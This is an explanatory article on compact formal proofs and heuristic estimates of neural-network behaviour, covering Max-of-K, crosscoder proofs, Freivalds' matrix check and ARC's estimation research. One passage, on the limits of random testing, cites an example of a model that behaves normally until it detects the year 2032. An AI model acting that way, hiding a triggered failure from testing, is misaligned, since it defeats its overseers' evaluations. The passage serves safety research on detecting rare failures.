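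The proposed crosscoder proofs for language models are further from the target. Gross described their length as the dataset size times the compute needed to run about two layers, plus the square of the number of features times the compute needed to run the whole network. The squared term comes from checking every pair of features for interactions. Neither he nor Filan could say whether this was shorter than brute force. It can only be shorter if the square of the number of features is smaller than the number of data points, so a million features would need a dataset of more than $10^{12}$ tokens. Gross also expected the bound to be vacuous unless the number of features came close to the number of data points. If he is right, any useful crosscoder proof of this form would be longer than brute force.

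### Checking a matrix product

Proof length counts only the computation needed to check a proof, so a proof can include the finished product of several matrices without counting the work of computing it. To deal with noise in the linear parts of a network, the proof could list all 4,096 entries of the leftover product, from which one can read off the true figure of 1.85. The checker would still have to confirm that the list is correct, and how much computation that takes is a well-known question in computer science.

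Checking a matrix product takes less computation if randomness is allowed. To check whether $AB = C$ for $n \times n$ matrices, Freivalds's 1979 method picks a random column $x$ of zeros and ones, computes $Bx$ and then $A(Bx)$, and compares the result with $Cx$. This takes about $3n^2$ multiplications, while multiplying $A$ by $B$ in the ordinary way takes $n^3$. If $AB$ and $C$ differ somewhere in column $j$, changing $x_j$ from 0 to 1 changes the difference between $A(Bx)$ and $Cx$, so at least one of the two values reveals the error. A wrong $C$ therefore passes at most half the time, and it passes 20 independent rounds less than once in a million.

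For the attention-score matrix, one round takes about 10,000 multiplications, and 20 rounds take about 205,000. Multiplying everything out takes 262,144, so the saving is small. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a width of 1,000, 20 rounds would take about a fiftieth of the work. The method would also apply to the copying matrix, which every sub-cubic proof still multiplies out. But it checks exact equality, so one would have to handle rounding errors separately, and it leaves a small chance that the bound is wrong, which a proof in the sense of Gross and colleagues does not allow.

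The obstacle is therefore the randomness. *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (2023) explains that the running time of Freivalds' method is essentially the best possible, and asks whether its random choices can be partly or completely removed. Nobody has found a way to remove them completely without losing the speed. Künnemann (2018), in *On Nondeterministic Derandomization of Freivalds' Algorithm*, notes that later versions need only about $\log_2 n$ random bits. Trying every setting of these bits would remove the randomness, but there are on the order of $n$ settings and each takes on the order of $n^2$ operations, for a total on the order of $n^3$. The fastest known check that is always right is to multiply the matrices and compare.

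Künnemann asks an easier question, almost exactly the one that compact proofs raise. Is there always a certificate (extra data that may take any amount of work to find) that lets a checker confirm the product in close to $n^2$ steps without randomness? This is an open problem. An earlier paper claimed to solve it, but Künnemann found an error in the argument.

He solved part of the problem for matrices of whole numbers. If $C$ has between 1 and $n$ wrong entries, a check without randomness can detect the error in close to $n^2$ steps. A single wrong entry among millions is therefore one of the easy cases. The hard case is a $C$ with many wrong entries, because their effects can cancel in the sums the checker computes. Noise in a network is difficult for a similar reason, since a method that uses little compute cannot determine which terms cancel.

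A compact proof doesn't need the exact product, only a limit on the size of its entries. In general this is no easier if the limit has to be good. Suppose that some method could always certify a limit within a factor of ten of the largest entry. Whenever a product was exactly zero, the method would have to certify a limit of zero, and so prove that the product is zero. That would be enough to check any product, because $AB = C$ exactly when

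$$\begin{pmatrix} A & -C \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} B \\ I \end{pmatrix} = AB - C = 0,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. So a method that gave good limits for all matrices in close to $n^2$ steps would answer Künnemann's question. This does not mean that compact proofs are impossible without solving it. A proof about one network can use a limit much larger than the true noise, as long as it is smaller than the explained part's lead, and it only has to work for that network's weights.

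Proving that no fast method exists would be just as hard. Multiplying the matrices out always gives the exact answer, so if every certificate for the noise took, say, at least $n^{2.1}$ steps to check, multiplying two matrices would take at least that many steps too. The fastest known algorithms take about $n^{2.37}$ steps. Many computer scientists hope for one that takes close to $n^2$, but whether one exists is a famous open question. A theorem that structureless noise has no short certificate, at least of this kind, would show that no such algorithm exists.

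### Certifying that random vectors are nearly perpendicular

Gross's example of random vectors in a high-dimensional space has the same problem. Take 10,000 random vectors of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions. The dot product of two of them is typically about 0.03 in size, and the largest among the 50 million pairs is about 0.19. The direct way to be certain of this for a particular set is to compute all 50 million dot products, each of which takes 1,000 multiplications.

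These dot products are the entries of the table of vectors times its own transpose. One could again include the table of dot products in the proof and check it by Freivalds' method, but checking it without randomness leads back to the open problem. Bounding the dot products with singular values takes somewhat less computation but gives nothing useful. The largest singular value of the table of dot products is about $(1+\sqrt{10})^2 \approx 17$, which shows only that no dot product is larger than about 16, while two vectors of length 1 can't have a dot product above 1.

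Gross's remark to Filan is an informal judgement that no fast method is known, and he didn't name the open problems he thought a faster one would have to solve. He made an exception for vectors chosen systematically instead of at random. For example, a standard construction gives 1,024 mutually perpendicular vectors in 1,024 dimensions whose entries are all $+1/32$ or $-1/32$. When these are combined with the 1,024 coordinate directions, any two of the 2,048 vectors have a dot product of 0 or $\pm 1/32$. The proof fits in a few lines because it follows from the construction and doesn't require checking each pair. Training, however, doesn't produce vectors with a known construction.

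### Theorems and expectations

None of these results is a proven limit on compact proofs for neural networks. The exponential growth in the random-matrix calculation comes from particular methods of bounding the noise, and a better method might avoid it. The complexity results show that finding a general solution would settle a problem that has been open for decades, and that proving none exists would settle another. But those results concern all possible matrices, while a proof about a network concerns one set of weights.

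People base their expectations for large networks on experience. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the Max-of-K study as a step toward a different goal. ARC's researchers write in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that they consider provable guarantees for large neural networks unworkable as a long-term goal. Gross is a little more hopeful about large models if developers are willing to change them to fit the explanation. But he told Filan that, for models as developers deploy them today, he doesn't expect proofs much shorter than running the model on every input.

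## Ways to remove the noise or to settle for less than proof

The previous sections took the trained network as given. A developer who controls the training can instead change the network to make it easier to prove things about. Someone who doesn't need certainty can keep the network and replace the worst-case bound with an estimate.

### Training the noise away

Fine-tuning means training an already trained network a little further. In March 2025, Gross told Filan that he was advising projects that tried to use it to suppress noise "to the point that we get networks that we could prove things about". He gave no results, but we can roughly calculate what the method could gain from the published bounds for Max-of-K.

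The noise in the attention scores is a product of four leftover matrices. The recursive max row-diff bound, which takes about one pass through the weights to compute, is proportional to the size of each. The bound is loose because it multiplies worst cases, but halving all four matrices would divide it by 16, from 97 to about 6. The proof would then have to allow for an error of less than one step between neighbouring numbers, instead of 14 steps.

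Two of the four matrices, however, consist of token vectors, which the copying matrix and the direct path also use. The parts of these vectors that the attention scores ignore probably let the network tell 41 from 42 when it copies. The other two matrices, $Q$ and $K$, affect only the attention scores. Replacing $Q$ with its rank-one part would be enough to remove the noise, because the whole product would then be rank-one. Gross told Filan he thought replacing the attention scores with their rank-one part improves the network. After such a change, a proof that takes only linear time to handle the attention scores should reach a bound of about 70%, up from 32%. The bound could not go much higher, because the remaining loss has other causes.

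Fine-tuning, taken to its limit, produces a network that matches its explanation exactly. In the group-multiplication study, replacing the weights with idealised ones improved the training measure for every network that fit the explanation. One could use the idealised network instead and prove that it is always right by running it on a single input. But the trained network would then only have supplied ideas for a program that people could have written themselves.

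Fine-tuning is more useful when people can explain only part of what a network does, but in those cases it may remove something the network needs. In modular addition, penalizing everything except each neuron's main frequency would have removed the small second frequency, which helps exactly where the main one is weak. The mistake would at least be visible, because accuracy would fall as the penalized weights shrank.

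The resulting guarantee covers only the altered network. This limit doesn't matter if the developer deploys that network. Gross has in mind uses with stakes so high that developers will accept the downsides of changing the model.

### Choosing directions by rule

Fine-tuning can't remove noise that comes from other circuits doing useful work, as the token vectors in Max-of-K do. For this case Gross suggested derandomisation, replacing an arrangement that happens to work on average with one that works by construction. The obstacle, described in the last section, is that nobody knows how to certify with little computation that a set of random vectors is nearly perpendicular.

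Suppose a layer stores 2,048 features as unit vectors in 1,024 dimensions. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of the layer's activity with that feature's direction. If several features are on at strength 1, each of the others adds its overlap with the feature being read. Two random directions typically overlap by about 0.03, but the largest overlap among the 2 million pairs is about 0.16. A proof that uses only this largest value must assume that every other active feature interferes by 0.16 in the harmful direction. With three features on, a feature that is on still reads at least $1 - 2 \times 0.16 = 0.68$, and one that is off reads at most $3 \times 0.16 = 0.48$. With four on, the two ranges intersect, so the proof fails.

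The same argument works for up to sixteen active features if we replace the random directions with the 2,048 systematic ones from the last section, whose overlaps never exceed $1/32$. Known constructions give more than half a million directions in 1,024 dimensions with the same largest overlap, so the number of directions is not an obstacle.

The difference would hardly affect how well the network works, so the gain is almost entirely in what one can prove. With the random arrangement, the interference is typically only about 0.12 when sixteen random features are on.

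Gross said he thought derandomisation would be necessary, but did not say he had tried it. It seems much harder than fine-tuning, because one would have to know all the features that share a layer and then rewrite every matrix that writes or reads them. The weights would also have to match the construction exactly, since any further training would move them away from it and create new noise. Trained networks may place related features at particular angles for a reason, and a table of fixed directions would discard that information.

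### Turning a crosscoder into a proof

Both methods start from an explanation, which people have so far had to write by hand. A crosscoder, an auxiliary network that breaks down the activity of several layers into one shared set of features, could supply the explanation automatically.

The proof includes an encoded copy of the dataset, which lists the active features and their strengths for every token. Making this copy requires running the network on all the data, but that counts as finding the proof and doesn't add to its length. Let $u$ be the list of feature strengths for an input $x$, let $a^l(x)$ be the network's true activity after layer $l$, and let $D^l$ be the matrix with which the crosscoder reconstructs that activity from $u$. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* considers a simplified network whose loss is the distance between the activity after the last layer, $N$, and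 the correct output $y$. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|a^N(x)-y\| \;\le\; \|a^N(x)-D^N u\| + \|D^N u-y\|.$$

The second term is the loss the network would have if the crosscoder were perfect. The checker can compute it from the encoded data without running any layers.

The first term is the crosscoder's error after the last layer, and the proof has to limit it by working through the network. The checker reconstructs the activity at the first layer and compares it with the actual input. This gives a distance $\varepsilon_0$, so the true activity lies somewhere in a ball of that radius around the reconstruction. Each layer $f^l$ then changes the radius:

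$$\varepsilon_l \;\le\; K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \tau_l, \qquad \tau_l = \|f^l(D^{l-1}u) - D^l u\|.$$

Here $K_l$ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two points, and $\tau_l$ is the error added when the crosscoder's description of one layer doesn't lead exactly to its description of the next. The bound multiplies an early error by the factors of all later layers. If every factor were 3, the bound on a starting error would grow 6,561-fold over eight layers. For a layer that is just a matrix, $K_l$ is its largest singular value, so this bound has the same weakness as multiplying the four largest singular values in Max-of-K.

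Computing $\tau_l$ separately for every input would take as much work as running the network, so the proof passes each feature through the layer on its own and adds up the results. This would be exact if features never interacted, but they do whenever several feed the same nonlinear neuron. The paper therefore picks the feature with the largest effect on each neuron, called the dominant feature, and counts the contributions of all the others as error.

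Filan asked why the proof should stop at pairs of features when three or five might interact. Gross answered that the groups can be any size, and that larger groups give tighter bounds but longer proofs. Without comparing pairs, one couldn't identify the strongest feature at a neuron. If 100 features were active, the proof would have to treat each one as the strongest and count the other 99 as full-size errors. Pairs are a default, and a large measured error shows where a proof needs larger groups.

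The paper tested this on a small language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, using a crosscoder with 1,536 features. In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature accounted for an average of 30% of the total size of the features' contributions to a neuron. The other contributions, which count as error, were therefore more than twice as large in total as the dominant one, which counts as explained. Penalizing the non-dominant contributions during training raised the dominant feature's share to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. A stronger penalty raised it to 80% but increased the reconstruction error by about 20%.

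This resembles fine-tuning against noise, but it changes the explanation instead of the network, so any guarantee would still cover the original network. The features also seem to stay readable, since a language model's descriptions of them predicted where they would be active about as well with the penalty as without it.

The researchers deleted all but the dominant feature at every neuron of a layer. With a moderate penalty, the dominant features alone kept 63% of the performance that the full set recovered, compared with 10% for the ordinary crosscoder. This supports the idea that one feature per neuron can account for much of the computation, but an ablation on 10,000 tokens doesn't prove a bound. The crosscoder also got worse with depth. With all its features, it recovered more than 90% of the performance in the first layer but only 13% in the last.

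The paper reports a non-vacuous bound for a given layer of neurons, but not for the whole model. It gives explicit formulas for the interaction error of the neurons, a preliminary version for attention, and none for layer normalisation, a rescaling step between layers. The researchers expect tighter bounds to make the proofs longer.

Better features would help with $\tau_l$ but not with the stretching factors, which depend on the network. Gross regards that part as uninteresting because it reflects the difference between the worst case and the random case and is the same for every network. He is right to set it aside if the goal is to learn which features interact, but for a proof it is the noise problem again, and the crosscoder doesn't help with it. A proof of this kind would also cover only the inputs in its dataset, and the last section showed that it might be longer than running the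 network on them.

### Estimating the noise instead of bounding it

Mathematicians often estimate quantities by assuming that things are unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise. For example, the usual heuristic argument that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two takes the known density of the primes and assumes that whether a number is prime has nothing to do with whether the number two above it is. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, asked whether such reasoning has a general framework. A heuristic estimate is not a proof, and it has to be reconsidered if someone points out a connection between quantities it treated as unrelated.

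The noise in the Max-of-K attention scores makes a good example. Each entry of the noise term is a sum of $32^3 = 32{,}768$ products, and each product has one factor from each of the four leftover matrices. If the signs of the products are unrelated, the sum should be about zero, and its average square is the number of products times the average square of each factor. Let $F_1, \dots, F_4$ be the Frobenius norms of the matrices, which have 2,048, 1,024, 1,024 and 2,048 entries. Their product is about 1,930, so

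$$\text{average of } N_{ij}^2 \;\approx\; 32^3 \cdot \frac{F_1^2}{2048}\cdot\frac{F_2^2}{1024}\cdot\frac{F_3^2}{1024}\cdot\frac{F_4^2}{2048} \;\approx\; 0.028.$$

A typical entry therefore has size 0.17. If the entries are roughly normally distributed, the largest difference within any of the 64 rows should be a little over 1, but it is actually 1.85.

The best proven bound that uses only these four norms is 2,732. The bound and the estimate each take one pass through the weights, but the estimate is off by less than a factor of two, while the bound is off by a factor of about 1,500. The random-replacement test, which multiplied out random matrices instead of using a formula, got slightly closer than the estimate, with an average of 1.31.

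The estimate is too low, and nothing in the calculation shows this. It doesn't account for errors being larger when the last token and the key token are both large numbers. An estimator could use this pattern by keeping a separate average square for each token, which takes no more time and would raise the estimate if the token vectors are the source.

Heuristic estimates can also be too high. For the modular-addition network, assuming that the neurons have independent random phases gives an estimate about six times the measured error at one frequency. Correcting this estimate under the presumption of independence requires finding out how training arranged the phases.

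Filan suggested to Gross a way of using randomness that keeps more certainty. One could compute a random sample of the noise matrix's entries and infer the size of the rest. If 300 random entries are all small, one can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the entries are large. This assumes nothing about the weights, because the only randomness is in the choice of entries. But up to 40 of the 4,096 entries could still be large, and a few large entries might matter a lot. Gross liked the idea and was looking for someone to work on it. He said he hadn't worked out how to combine the results for different paths through a network that share the same matrices.

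Gross expects that the two approaches can be combined, with proofs about the structured parts of a network and heuristic or sampled estimates for whatever looks random. He said this is his view, not ARC's.

### Estimating a network's behaviour from its weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants estimates because some failures are too rare to find by testing. Its *Competing with sampling* describes a plan to train one system to detect catastrophic outputs and then train a model to make the detector fire as rarely as possible, which requires an estimate of how often it fires. Suppose the detector fires only when three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. Random testing would need about $10^{18}$ inputs to find one such case. Someone who understood the model well enough to know that the conditions are independent could measure each one separately, with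 about 3 million inputs in total, and multiply the results.

The post proposes a conjecture that ARC calls the matching sampling principle, which says that for every type of network there should be an estimator of the average output that does at least as well as random sampling with the same computation. The estimator receives the network's weights and an explanation at most about as long as the weights. In the time it takes to run the network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs, its squared error should be at most $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output, which is what averaging over $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs would achieve. ARC's researchers hope that an estimator that always matches sampling will do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

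The estimator must also be mechanistic, though ARC has no formal definition of the word. Roughly, it must never extrapolate from the inputs it has checked to those it hasn't. Suppose a rough calculation from the weights gives an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 test inputs. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would adjust its estimate only for the 100 inputs it has checked, out of perhaps billions, so the estimate would stay near 0 until an explanation showed why the other inputs should also give 1.

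ARC's most developed result concerns networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes how to use the weights of one particular network, made of layers of nonlinear neurons, to estimate its average output over normally distributed inputs without running any input through it.

Their algorithm tracks the distribution of the network's activity one layer at a time, describing each distribution by summary statistics called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the neurons' averages, the second-order ones are their variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution is from normal. Multiplying by a weight matrix changes the cumulants according to an exact rule. For the nonlinear step, the algorithm approximates the neuron's function with the first terms of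 a series. Tracking cumulants up to a higher order $K$ takes more computation and usually gives a better estimate.

Choosing which terms to drop takes care even when the weights are random. Covariances between different neurons shrink as the network gets wider, so their higher powers hardly matter. Each neuron's own variance doesn't shrink, so the algorithm handles a neuron's own statistics separately and, when $K$ is odd, tracks one extra number. When Wu, Lecomte and colleagues removed both adjustments, the error no longer shrank with width.

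In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the algorithm had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling with the same number of FLOPs for two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller for four. With eight layers, the versions that tracked cumulants up to the fourth order were less accurate than sampling. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed depth and high enough accuracy, the advantage grows in proportion to the width. The proof covers neurons with polynomial activation functions and averages over random weights, so it doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate for any single network. The FLOP counts also overstate the method's speed advantage, because a small share of its operations takes up most of the running time in the current code.

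Proofs that ignore signs give much looser bounds in wider networks, as the last section showed, but ARC's estimates get more accurate because more random deviations average out. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues conjecture that the squared error of these estimates is at most a constant times $(L/n)^K$ for $L$ hidden layers of width $n$. If so, when $K$ is 3, doubling the depth would multiply this limit by 8, and doubling the width as well would cancel the increase.

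The Max-of-K networks and language models have trained weights, though, and ARC has achieved much less with those. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked slightly less well than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates are reliable only while the weights are random. They suggest splitting trained weights into a structured part and a random part, as Gross and colleagues do with the attention scores.

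In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was also working on networks with two layers of weights and a very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer is trained. It reported substantial progress but no full solution. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later personal overview by one of its researchers, admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem that requires identifying structure and passing it to an estimator, and that continued failure to do so would be "a huge red flag". ARC has also launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve its algorithms, again for random networks.

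ARC proposes finding the structure by watching training as it happens. Most cryptographers believe that it is possible to scramble a program so that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond its outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, studying them afterwards would not reveal the structure. An algorithm that followed the training could record each piece of structure as it appeared. ARC hopes this would take no more computation than the training itself, so the total would at most double. Compact proofs start from the finished weights and don't use this record, though someone could use it to find a proof.

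### Why not just test the network on random inputs?

For average accuracy, random testing is hard to beat. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the accuracy on $n$ random inputs can be from the true accuracy. The chance that they differ by $t$ or more is at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. To be within one percentage point with 95% confidence, one needs

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 0.01^2} \;\approx\; 18{,}400.$$

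The required number of inputs, 18,400, doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of possible inputs. Gross told Filan that the brute-force run for Max-of-4 takes about 60 to 90 seconds, so running 18,400 inputs would take about a tenth of a second. They would show an accuracy close to 99.9%, while the useful proofs that take the least compute establish 28% to 70%. For the maximum of twenty numbers, where brute force is impossible, 18,400 inputs are still enough.

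People who work on proofs and estimates have three replies. One is that sampling misses rare failures. If a network makes no mistakes on $n$ random inputs, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a billion at that confidence takes about 3 billion inputs.

ARC's algorithms do well on this problem, at least for random networks. In one test, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues estimated the probability that an output passes a high threshold, using about as much computation as running the network on 5,695 random inputs. For probabilities 100 times too small to show up in such a sample, their typical error was under 30%. Their method still beat all the alternatives for probabilities nearly 10,000 times too small.

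Judged only by their accuracy bounds, existing proofs do worse than sampling on rare failures, since a bound of 95% allows a failure rate of 5%. But the cubic proof for Max-of-K also identifies particular groups of sequences, about 95% of the total, on which the network is certain to be right. Sampling can't establish that for any group without testing every sequence in it. The two methods can also be combined. Using all 18,400 random tests on the 5% of sequences that the proof leaves open would shrink the margin of error for the overall accuracy from one percentage point to about 0.05 percentage points.

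Sampling can also understate failures that become common when the inputs change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No sample of today's inputs would include the failure, but it would become common later. In a milder case, the Max-of-K networks copy numbers below about 7 unreliably, but all four numbers are that small in only about one sequence in 7,000. A random sample of 18,400 sequences would include two or three of these, with almost no effect on the measured accuracy. If someone used the network only on small numbers, it would often be wrong. A proof that handles each maximum separately would not certify the sequences whose maximum the network copies unreliably, so the weakness would be visible in advance.

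This reply is strongest for changes that nobody has anticipated. If the new inputs are known, one can draw another 18,400 of them, and the sample will probably be more informative than a proof. Reweighting a proof is easy but can ruin the bound. For example, the sub-cubic proof doesn't cover sequences in which another number is too close to the maximum, so its bound would be close to zero on a distribution made up mostly of such sequences. A crosscoder proof has no advantage here, because it covers a fixed set of inputs, and a failure in 2032 would be outside that set. Heuristic estimates need a mathematical description of the inputs, which exists for normally distributed numbers but not for what people will type into a chatbot. ARC's researchers have only begun to think about that problem.

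The remaining reply is that the goal is to understand the network, and measuring its accuracy doesn't help much with that. Proofs have helped at least once, when certificates separated two explanations of the group networks that interventions could not tell apart.

But this is a reason to measure how much work an explanation saves, which doesn't require worst-case bounds. Gross said that a probabilistic version of compact proofs would look a lot like causal scrubbing, a test that replaces whatever is unimportant according to an explanation with values from other random inputs. The score would be the computation needed to evaluate the explanation plus the computation needed to check that it matches the network. It would still penalise an explanation that consisted of the whole network, but it would not penalise a good explanation for harmless noise. Gross acknowledged to Filan that current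 interpretability research looks "horrible" when judged strictly by compact proofs, but he attributed much of this to the research having a different aim.

ARC wants explanations that an algorithm can use, rather than ones a person can understand, because it expects that a full explanation of a large network could be as long as the network and just as hard to read. It judges an explanation by whether it improves an estimate. If someone could improve estimates equally well without explanations, ARC would lose its main reason for wanting them, but Gross would still want to know how the network works.
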